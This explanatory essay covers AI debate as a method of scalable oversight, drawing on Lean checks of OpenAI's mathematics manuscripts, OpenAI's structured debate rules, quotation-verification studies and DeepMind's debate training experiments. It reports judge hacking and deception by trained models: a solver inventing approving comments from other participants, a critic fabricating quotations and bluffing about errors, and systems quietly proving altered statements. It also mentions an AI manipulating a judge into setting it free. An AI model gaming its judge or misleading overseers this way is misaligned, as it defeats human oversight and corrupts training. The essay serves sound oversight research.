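OpenAI provided a large test on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. The manuscripts covered 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had attempted roughly 4,000, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

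If each of the 372 problems had one main result, about 156 of those results had a machine-checked proof. That is around 4% of the problems the model attempted. This is impressive mathematically because many of the problems were open research questions, but it is low coverage, even in the subject best suited to formal proof.

The other manuscripts depend on people to find mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

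Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have first announced only the results that had Lean proofs. In practice, this would have been an answer restriction. It would have delayed more than half of the main results, but readers would have had much better reason to believe the ones announced first.

The time needed to formalise proofs may explain why OpenAI didn't wait. For a smaller release in August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that its staff helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness, which is much easier with ten results than with hundreds.

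### When a correct proof answers a different question

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the person wanted to ask. Suppose a debater wants to show that a company can't make a loss. It writes revenue and costs as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and proves that revenue minus costs is never below zero. Lean accepts the proof because its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The proof is correct, but a company with revenue of 3 and costs of 5 has still made a loss.

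Small changes of wording can have the same effect. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that certain functions always reach a highest value, whose formal version has to specify that the function's domain isn't empty. For the same reason, "every group has a tallest member" is false if a group can be empty. A debater who forgot this condition couldn't prove the statement, so someone would probably notice the mistake.

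A translation mistake is worse when it makes the statement easier to prove. "Someone in this room is at least as tall as everyone" might become "for everyone in this room, there is someone at least as tall". Lean would accept a proof of the second statement, which is trivially true because each person is as tall as themselves. In a pilot study reported in *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning in some way. If a designer relied on that system without checking its translations, a proof checker could not reduce the resulting error rate.

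Many tests of translation measure how often the result compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as well-formed. *MathAtlas* (2026) counts a translation as correct only if it also has the same meaning as the original. This is hard to measure automatically, because one statement can have several good translations. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses 227 statements from university textbooks, none of which has an official translation. A person or an AI model therefore has to judge whether the meaning is the same, and a debater can try to mislead that judge.

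The benchmark also contains 18 statements that are false as printed or have lost necessary context. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) defines faithfulness independently of whether the statement is true, so a faithful translation of a false statement is also false. A system rewarded for successful proofs has an incentive to quietly correct the statement. The person who asked would then receive a proof of a different statement and might never learn that their claim was wrong.

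The formal proof can also differ from the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and a false proof of it, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That factoring is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof.

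The statement was true, so a user who only wanted to know whether it was true would not be misled. But a user who saw "checked in Lean" beside the written argument might believe the false factorisation. If success means only that Lean accepts the result, a system that starts from a wrong argument has to find a different one. A debater could use the same mismatch between the written argument and the Lean proof to make a bad explanation look reliable.

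Bastounis and colleagues found such differences in OpenAI's most famous proof, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had shown that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest estimate in Lean requires five and is therefore weaker. Another bound differs between the paper and Lean in both content and proof.

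They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Even a correct solution may not answer the question people care about most. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that the result concerns a fluid under a specially designed outside force, which he considers far more questionable than the case without one. Running Lean again can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which problem was worth solving.

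### Debating the translation

When software can check a proof, debaters only have to argue about whether the formal statement matches the question. The public leaderboard on Lean's website separates these two tasks. Software verifies submitted proofs, but new problem statements go through a careful review before they join the benchmark.

Debate may suit this kind of review. An opponent can often expose a bad translation with one example, such as an empty room or a company that earns 3 and spends 5. The judge can check the example without understanding the proof. A dispute over a few lines is also much easier to follow than one over a thousand pages.

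Some translations will still be too difficult for the judge to check, because the meaning of a short statement may depend on dozens of definitions, each of which could contain a mistake. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop and which no program can solve in all cases. If they are right, no perfect translator is possible, and designers can't expect to automate the review completely, although most textbook statements are much easier than the worst case.

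### What strict answers cost

A fixed list of answers can force debaters to choose between bad options. If the old bridge is safe for cars but not for lorries, neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is a good answer to a general question about it. Whichever debater wins, training rewards a misleading answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank answer in their formal definition of the list, and a debate could similarly include "neither". Debaters would then need to justify choosing it, for the same reason they have to justify claiming ignorance.

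A single number can leave out the most important part of an answer. Suppose a river has an equal chance of rising by four metres or not rising at all. If an answer *F* is scored as −(*F* − *o*)², where *o* is the actual rise, two metres has the highest expected score, −4, compared with −8 for zero or four. A town given that answer would think a wall two and a half metres high was safe, but the water would come over it half the time. Asking for the probability of each outcome would avoid this, but the answer would no longer be a single number.

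Committing to an answer early can penalize an honest debater who later learns she was wrong. If Alice has committed to 40 tonnes and Bob reveals a rusted beam, she should change her mind, but the rules reward her for defending the original figure. Irving and colleagues suggest a version in which a different agent speaks at each turn and receives a reward only for its own statement, so later agents have no reason to defend earlier agents' mistakes. But the judge then has to rate each statement separately, which may be much harder than deciding who won the debate.

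Requiring formal proof excludes the most questions, because many have no formal statement. People routinely reason with concepts that they can't define precisely, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who wants to know whether an AI system is honest might be able to prove that it never opens a particular file, but nobody knows how to define "honest" in a formal language such as Lean. If the rules allow only proofs, a debater may present the result about the file as though it settled the original question. The judge would then have to decide how much evidence of honesty that result provides, and a misleading argument could affect that decision as easily as before.

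## Structured rounds, cross-examination and verified quotations

Debaters have to use ordinary language for questions that nobody can state formally, but a designer can still restrict the form of their arguments. One restriction makes debaters split their case into a few short claims. Another makes them support statements about a document with exact quotations from it.

Rules like these can make irrelevant arguments easier to expose, though they can't prevent them. A debater who wants to show that an old bridge is safe might mention its famous designer. If the rules require a list of claims that together support "the bridge is safe", the opponent can challenge the step from a famous designer to a safe bridge, and the judge then only has to decide whether that step holds.

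### Short claims and one disputed objection

Barnes and colleagues wrote rules of this kind at OpenAI in late 2019, after dishonest debaters repeatedly escaped scrutiny in free-text debates. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a revised version in *Debate update*.

| Misleading move | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|
| Evading a question | Debaters make a few short claims, and the next round covers one disputed objection |
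| Making true claims with a false implication | Debaters may dispute which answer the claims support |
| Changing the meaning of a word | Debaters may question a saved copy of the opponent |
| Raising the same question again and again | Choosing the subject of the next round costs points |

In each round, both debaters write an argument at the same time, giving a position and two to four supporting claims in at most 250 characters, or about 40 words. Each then writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters. The debater who receives an objection can concede it or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to use, to test the rules under hard conditions.

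Their own example is about the number of primes up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says nine.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20 | There are eight |
| 2 | There are five primes up to 10 | There are four |
| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10 | There is only one |

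The judge only has to decide the last objection, so changing the subject doesn't help the dishonest debater.

The judge should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater therefore loses if the judge finds good evidence that it lied, and anything both debaters accept counts as true. This is easier than weighing two long cases against each other. But early in training both debaters may be partly dishonest, and Barnes and colleagues worry that a judge who rewards only perfect honesty would give them no reason to become a little more honest.

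Concessions are also hard to interpret. Under the rules, the judge should assume that a conceded objection would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues are fairly sure this is wrong. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning if she concedes an objection, and an 80% chance of defeating the objection if she challenges it. Since the next round decides the whole debate, she should concede. The judge would then treat an objection that had an 80% chance of failing as probably valid.

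### Disputing what the claims add up to

Suppose the dishonest debater argues that there are five primes up to 10 because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, both supporting claims are true, but the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice. An honest debater who can only challenge individual claims has no false claim to challenge.

The 2020 rules therefore add to every round the question of which answer its claims best support. The honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round and point out the double counting. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, she could accept that Sydney is the largest city and has the most famous buildings, but deny that this makes it the capital.

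Barnes and Christiano also made every round a choice between two answers, because it isn't always clear what it means for a single claim to be true. For example, people disagree about whether "The King of France is bald" is false or meaningless, since France has no king. It is easier to say that "France has no king" is a better answer to a question about the king's hair.

This rule gives the honest debater a place to explain why an implication is misleading, but the explanation can still be complicated. A debater can expose double counting in one sentence, but if the claims divide a physics problem in the wrong way, deciding which answer they support may be nearly as hard as solving the original problem.

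### Questioning a saved copy of the opponent

In the primes debate, the honest debater needs to know whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 before choosing what to attack. If it doesn't, the claim that there are two primes is false, and if it does, that claim is true but the total is wrong. A dishonest debater could wait for the attack and then adopt the other meaning.

Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to anything said since. The question and answer are each limited to 200 characters. Here the copy answers that "between" means more than 5 and no more than 10. The honest debater can then attack the claim that there are two such primes, and quote the answer if the opponent tries to redefine the word.

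The same method works on the earlier argument that water spills because the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more when its air escapes. The honest debater asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. If it refers to the ice alone, the total displacement doesn't have to increase, so the water doesn't have to spill. If it includes the air, the first step fails, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the other debater refuses to choose, the honest debater can show the judge the evasive answer.

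Debaters may ask a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer they like. If a dishonest copy chooses at random between two meanings, the chance that all ten answers agree is

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512

A debater with no settled meaning will almost certainly contradict itself. But an honest debater that gives a careless answer 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of giving at least one careless answer in ten attempts. An opponent that can choose which answer to show could make the honest debater look dishonest, unless the judge also learns how many answers were consistent.

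In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE, the earlier result, to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. A long computation may have a state too large for the judge to read, so any short description of it is ambiguous. Cross-examination makes the dishonest debater commit to every detail of that state, but the judge reads only the few that matter. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

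People can't save copies of themselves, so OpenAI's researchers tried to imitate the rule. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may return to the ambiguous statement, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there. In another, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes. A reader of the 2019 rules suggested that a team should lose whenever the debater and the teammate answer differently, but noted that an opponent could ask something so obscure that two honest people would disagree.

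Training AI systems under this rule could also be difficult. A debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of the same system, but it must also agree with its own saved copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players, where teammates have to choose the same move but can't communicate secretly. They think the game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle on a stable strategy.

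### Paying to choose the next question

If the rules picked a debater at random to choose the subject of each round, a dishonest debater could keep returning to whether there are three primes up to 5, and the debate might never reach a question the judge can settle. Barnes and Christiano therefore deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing. After each round, both debaters say whether they would accept the deduction. If only one would, that debater chooses the next subject, and if both would, the system picks one of them at random. The debate ends when neither would accept it.

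A dishonest debater can still stall, but loses points for doing so. The penalty has to be low enough that an honest debater will accept it to expose a small but important error.

Scores are also useful when debaters are uncertain. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says so, while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate turns out closer wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. The 2020 rules instead use a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. One such rule gives a debater

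score = log₂(probability assigned to what turned out to be true)

A perfect score is 0. The honest debater averages about −0.14 and the dishonest one about −0.27, because the rare mistake is penalized so heavily. Exaggerated confidence therefore lowers a debater's average score, but only if the judge can eventually tell whether the claim was true.

### Whether the rules worked

OpenAI's researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. They had originally planned to compare debate with what judges believed before seeing anything and after reading a single explanation. They adopted the higher target because they wanted honest debaters to have a clear advantage, and because it let them tell sooner whether a set of rules was failing.

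There is no published evidence that they met it. The 2019 writeup gives no accuracy figure for the structured rules and reports that the versions in use at the time still had many easily found failures. Cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but the researchers didn't measure its effect separately. By the end of 2020, they had rules to deal with evasion, misleading implications, ambiguity and looping, but no solution to long arguments whose errors neither debater could locate.

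The rules may still have helped, but OpenAI was changing them quickly to find a version that worked, so its debates can't show how much each rule contributed. Someone could test this by having the same debaters argue the same questions with and without each rule.

### Quotations that software checks

Researchers at New York University tried a simpler restriction. Debaters can write freely about a story the judge hasn't read and can quote from it. Software guarantees that the quoted words come from the story, so the judge doesn't have to trust the debater to quote accurately.

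In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) began with one argument for each answer. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each argument could be up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations of up to 250 characters. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

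The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and others saw the story, quotations and arguments. The researchers grouped the questions by how they had selected the wrong answers and report accuracy for each group. Accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with quotations, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

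One possible explanation was that the writers couldn't reply to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges still performed about as well without the arguments as with them.

Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with human debates in which judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Most of the debaters were undergraduates on the university's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but lost 0.05 points for each extra round. On average, the debates lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed only 3.5% of the story, so the judges weren't just reading the story through the quotations.

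The same format didn't help when GPT-4 supplied the arguments. Judges were right 78% of the time with AI debate and 80% with a single AI consultant. GPT-4 used only about 127 of the 500 characters available for new quotations in each round, while human debaters used 362. In debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted had already appeared.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a benefit with AI debaters. Their software marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched part of the story, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. For their strongest debaters, they generated 16 versions of each argument and had a model choose the most persuasive one.

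| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 76% | 54% | 48% |

More persuasive debaters also led AI judges to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led them to less accurate ones. This suggests that training could make debaters better at winning without making them mislead the judge more often. But choosing the best of 16 arguments selects much less strongly for arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses than training over thousands of debates would. The models had also already learned to be helpful and honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

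Michael and colleagues suggest that their debates worked better than the 2022 ones because judges couldn't skim the story and ignore the arguments, judges could question the debaters, and debaters always had to expect another reply. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the story from judges mattered most, since their debates had a fixed length and judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript.

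This fits the later finding by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues that debate clearly beat an unaided judge only on questions about a passage hidden from the judge. Verified quotations give the judge reliable information from a hidden text, but there is less evidence that they help a judge who already has the information and can't follow the reasoning.

### How a genuine quotation can mislead

Suppose the question is whether Anna forgave her brother, and the story contains the sentence "I forgive you is what you want me to say, and I won't." A debater could quote "I forgive you", and the software would verify it. The opponent could easily expose this trick by quoting the rest of the sentence.

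A misleading selection of quotations from a whole story is harder to expose. Parrish and colleagues give an example in which the question asks what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retired space pilot in a science-fiction story. The right answer is that he didn't expect people to treat him as a celebrity in a fashionable bar. The writer defending the wrong answer pointed to his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch, and used genuine quotations to show that he would have preferred a more practical gift and was content to retire on a small income. The quotations make him seem modest, but they don't show that his behaviour at the banquet was the best example of his humility.

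Judges may also count quotations instead of weighing them. In the condition with arguments, each additional quotation made judges 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. If one debater quotes three weak passages and the other quotes a single decisive one, the weaker case may look better documented.

An opponent reduces this danger. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An honest debater can reveal such evidence, but has to find it first. Michael and colleagues report that the honest debater failed to present important evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Similarly, the most common error in Khan and colleagues' study was that the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotations.

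These failures might become rarer as debaters improve, but dishonest debaters would also get better at selecting evidence. A debater may need to show that something is missing from the text. If Alice says that the captain never received an order, she can't use a quotation to show that the order is absent. The judge has to infer this from Bob's failure to quote the order, which is reasonable only if Bob would have found it had it been there.

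### Resolving a disagreement instead of winning it

Structured rounds and quotations restrict how debaters argue, but each side still tries to persuade the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing this contest. Two models that have independently given different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, which may be a premise, a reasoning step or a smaller question. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads the discussion and gives a verdict.

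Two engineers using the same method to discuss an old bridge might find that they agree about the weight of the lorries and the strength of new steel, but that only one of them assumes a beam has rusted. Someone can then inspect the beam to check.

The researchers tested two pairs of models on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level. They used only questions on which the two models disagreed and one was right. As another comparison, the judge read arguments from both models that did not reply to each other.

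| Models | Debate | Joint resolution | Separate arguments | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% | 56.5% | 59.3% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 46.3% | 67.6% | 54.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 49.2% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 64.6% |

Joint resolution beat debate by about 13 points on average, and in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. It usually did better even when the researchers balanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time. But with GPT-4o and Claude, separate arguments worked better. On average, a judge who always accepted the stronger model's answer would have done slightly better than one who read the joint discussion, although a judge may not know which model is stronger.

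The judges rarely had a crux to check, because the models agreed in 607 of 619 discussions. The judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of those. Since about 38% of verdicts were wrong, most of the errors must have come from models agreeing on the wrong answer. Joint resolution therefore relies mainly on the models to correct each other. Debate did better than joint resolution by 2.8 to 3.7 points with stronger judges, who could make better use of an argument between opponents.

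Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model could defeat either method, and they didn't train models to resolve disagreements. Training with a reward based on the judge's approval could teach two models to agree on whatever the judge was likely to accept. The results are a good reason to let honest models change their positions, but they provide little evidence about dishonest ones.

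### What strict forms cost

A limit of 250 characters leaves little room to explain an unfamiliar concept. To avoid confusion in the iceberg debate, a debater might write: "Displacement means the volume of water that the ice and the air inside it push aside together, before any air escapes." That sentence uses almost half the limit and defines only one term. "Weight" may need a definition too, because buoyancy in air makes the force with which an iceberg presses down slightly less than its mass times gravity.

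OpenAI's rules let debaters label a phrase with a number and refer back to it, as in "(3) implies (4)". This saves space, and the judge can trust that the reference is accurate, but it doesn't help a judge who never understood the phrase. Letting debaters write more would allow better explanations, but the judge would have more to read and a debater could hide an error more easily.

Strict debate formats also create some of the ambiguity they are meant to control, because a claim that was clear in the middle of a long explanation may become unclear when debaters isolate it for the next round. Even the original physics questions could be ambiguous, so Barnes and Christiano let debaters consult a "question-definer", who could explain the wording but saw neither the debate nor the correct answer. Outside an experiment, a question's meaning may depend on why the user asked it.

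Verified quotations require a text that the judge has reason to trust. In a test about a story, the story is correct by definition, but software that checks a quotation from a website shows only that the words appear there. The AI advisers in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates could cite misinformation, which would still have been false if quoted exactly.

Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations for mathematics and experimental data for physics. A debater could run a program in front of the judge, for example, instead of describing what it does. This would make some false claims easy to expose, but a debater could still choose a test that the program happens to pass.

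Some knowledge has no source to quote. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness from a pattern learned over thousands of cases without being able to say which of those cases matter, and an AI system may learn similar patterns from its training data. If the rules allow only claims with verifiable evidence, an honest debater can't use that knowledge, even when it is the best reason to believe the answer.

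## Limits on the length of arguments during training

A word limit is the simplest restriction on arguments, because software can enforce it without analyzing what a debater says. Irving and colleagues suggested short statements in 2018 to guard against the extreme danger that a very capable AI system might use text alone to talk a judge into doing something harmful. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough, so a debater would need many statements to manipulate the judge, and its opponent could win by pointing out the manipulation.

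This assumes that manipulation is slow enough for Bob to get a turn before it succeeds, and that the judge is still willing to believe him. Irving and colleagues hoped that early attempts would be easy to detect, for instance if one agent began to win every debate it spoke first in. They acknowledged that detection wouldn't help if the first successful attempt set a dangerous system free.

Recent training experiments suggest that a debater can win unfairly just by writing longer arguments when the judge is an AI model.

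### How DeepMind trained its debaters

The most direct evidence on length limits comes from an experiment Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained further, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

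Both debaters could reason privately before writing, and Alice's solution had no word limit. The researchers limited Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced his reward in proportion to any excess. In the main experiment, Alice couldn't reply to the critique.

For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob, so the judge saw only her solution. They also trained her with rewards from a program that compared her answer with the correct one. That gave an approximate upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

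After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer from the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that Bob may lie, as long as Alice learns to give correct answers.

### How they measured the judge

The researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Like macro-F1, described earlier, it gives a judge little credit for approving nearly everything, because it takes account of all four possible outcomes:

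MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Here *TP* is the number of right answers the judge approves, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it approves and *FN* the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. This invented example compares two judges who each see 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

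| | Lenient judge | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 74 | 57 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2 | 19 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| MCC | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The lenient judge is just as accurate, but it would reward Alice for almost any answer.

Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as the sign of judge hacking. MCC could also fall without hacking, if Alice stopped making obvious mistakes and only subtle ones remained. That can't fully explain the drop in the runs without Bob, because Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising.

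### What the critic achieved

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. The gap between the judge alone and the correct answers is 4.7 points, so debate recovered about 45% of it.

That percentage is rough, because the top figure comes from a single training run. If that figure had been one point lower, debate would have recovered 57% of the gap, and if it had been one point higher, 37%. The researchers also calculated a 99.9% chance that debate had the higher peak, but they say this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

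More importantly, Alice's accuracy declined after its peak when she trained without Bob, but stayed close to it when she trained with him. The judge's MCC also held steady for much longer with Bob. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment. Debate was slower, partly because only half of each batch of training examples went towards improving Alice's solutions.

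Without a critic, Alice's tricks were crude. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice reasoned that each of the first seven letters might or might not remain, and answered 2⁷, or 128. She assumed that letter 9 always came first in the afternoon, but the secretary may already have typed it, or it may arrive after some of the others are finished. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which gives 704 orders in total.

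Alice followed her solution with made-up comments from the other participants, including "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and the judge accepted it. She impersonated other participants in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training.

With Bob in the game, Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

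### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he soon won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute Bob's wins to verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to favour longer text whatever its quality.

The collapse may happen partly because Alice learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. If the judge approves 80% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones, a right answer earns 0.5 more on average. If Bob is so persuasive that the judge approves only 2% of her right answers and 1% of her wrong ones, the difference falls to 0.01, and Alice earns almost nothing extra for getting the mathematics right.

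Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar results, so the exact number doesn't seem to matter much within that range. The researchers report no tests between 150 words and no limit at all, and they give no figures for the unlimited runs. The evidence for the word limit is therefore weaker than the evidence for adding a critic, although the failure they describe was severe.

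The word limit didn't make Bob honest. He wrote in bold and capital letters, insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw, and complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. In most runs, he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and misleading the judge was described as a failure of his role. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did, and he behaved the same way as in runs where he was instructed to attack. Asking for honesty had little effect because Bob's reward depended on defeating Alice. The word limit worked better, probably because he was penalized for breaking it.

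Short bluffs may at least be easier to check. In one debate, Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and Bob claimed she had contradicted herself in a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim.

### Balancing the game in other ways

A word limit in effect handicaps Bob, which offsets his advantage of speaking second. He can study Alice's solution before he speaks, while Alice has to write something that will survive any objection he might think of. Irving and colleagues expected that the order of play might give one side an advantage, and they suggested several remedies, including having both debaters speak at the same time or holding two debates with the order swapped.

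They also suggested giving the weaker side extra points, as Go players do. That wouldn't help in DeepMind's experiment, where Alice's reward is her share of the judge's votes, because adding the same bonus to every solution wouldn't change which ones earn the most.

A word limit also restricts good criticism. A critic can say "15 is 3 times 5" in a few words, but a subtle gap in a long proof may take a page to explain. Kenton and colleagues worry that Bob may be unable to make some important criticisms, in which case Alice could learn to make exactly the mistakes that Bob can't explain in 150 words. OpenAI's human debaters faced the same problem with a limit of 250 characters.

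Limiting length can also encourage other tricks. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this in training without debate. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to get high scores from an automatic rater, and deducted points for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change occurred when they trained it without the penalty. With the penalty, its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that score and the length of answers would have thought the penalty had worked.

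DeepMind's results don't fit this pattern neatly. Bob was more aggressive with a 150-word limit than with lower limits, so a tighter limit didn't seem to lead him to use bold type and emphatic language. But this is an impression from reading debates. A proper check would measure how Bob's confidence and tone change as the limit tightens.

A limit that suits one judge may also be wrong for another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three of five AI judges preferred longer answers even when the extra text was filler. Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. A developer who replaces the judge would therefore need to test the limit again.

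### A weaker judge and a stricter format

Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to give its verdict in fewer than fifty words. Bob bluffed more boldly against this judge. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Software that verified quotations, as in the reading experiments described earlier, could have exposed some of these bluffs.

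Letting Alice reply made the weaker judge more reliable. When she could reply, her accuracy under this judge nearly matched her accuracy under the normal judge without a reply. Her replies were full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Replying gave no advantage with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that rebuttals made no difference in their debates, which didn't involve training.

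Alice could also learn from a judge whom Bob was misleading. In some runs with the weaker judge, both debaters had instructions to deceive it. Bob invented errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debates, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same. She gradually began to ignore her instructions and solve the problems correctly, presumably because right answers still won more often than wrong ones.

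Restricting the solver was less successful. In a version without a critic, the researchers made Alice write her solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit. They intended this to make her work easier to check, much like the short claims in OpenAI's rules. But her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary runs without a critic and then fell quickly.

Kenton and colleagues speculate that the model spent effort on formatting that it would otherwise have spent on mathematics. Alternatively, a tidy list of steps may make a wrong solution look more careful than it is. They didn't examine these solutions in detail, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Still, the result suggests that a restriction can fail even when it seems to make the judge's work easier.

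### Judge hacking in a "safe" subject

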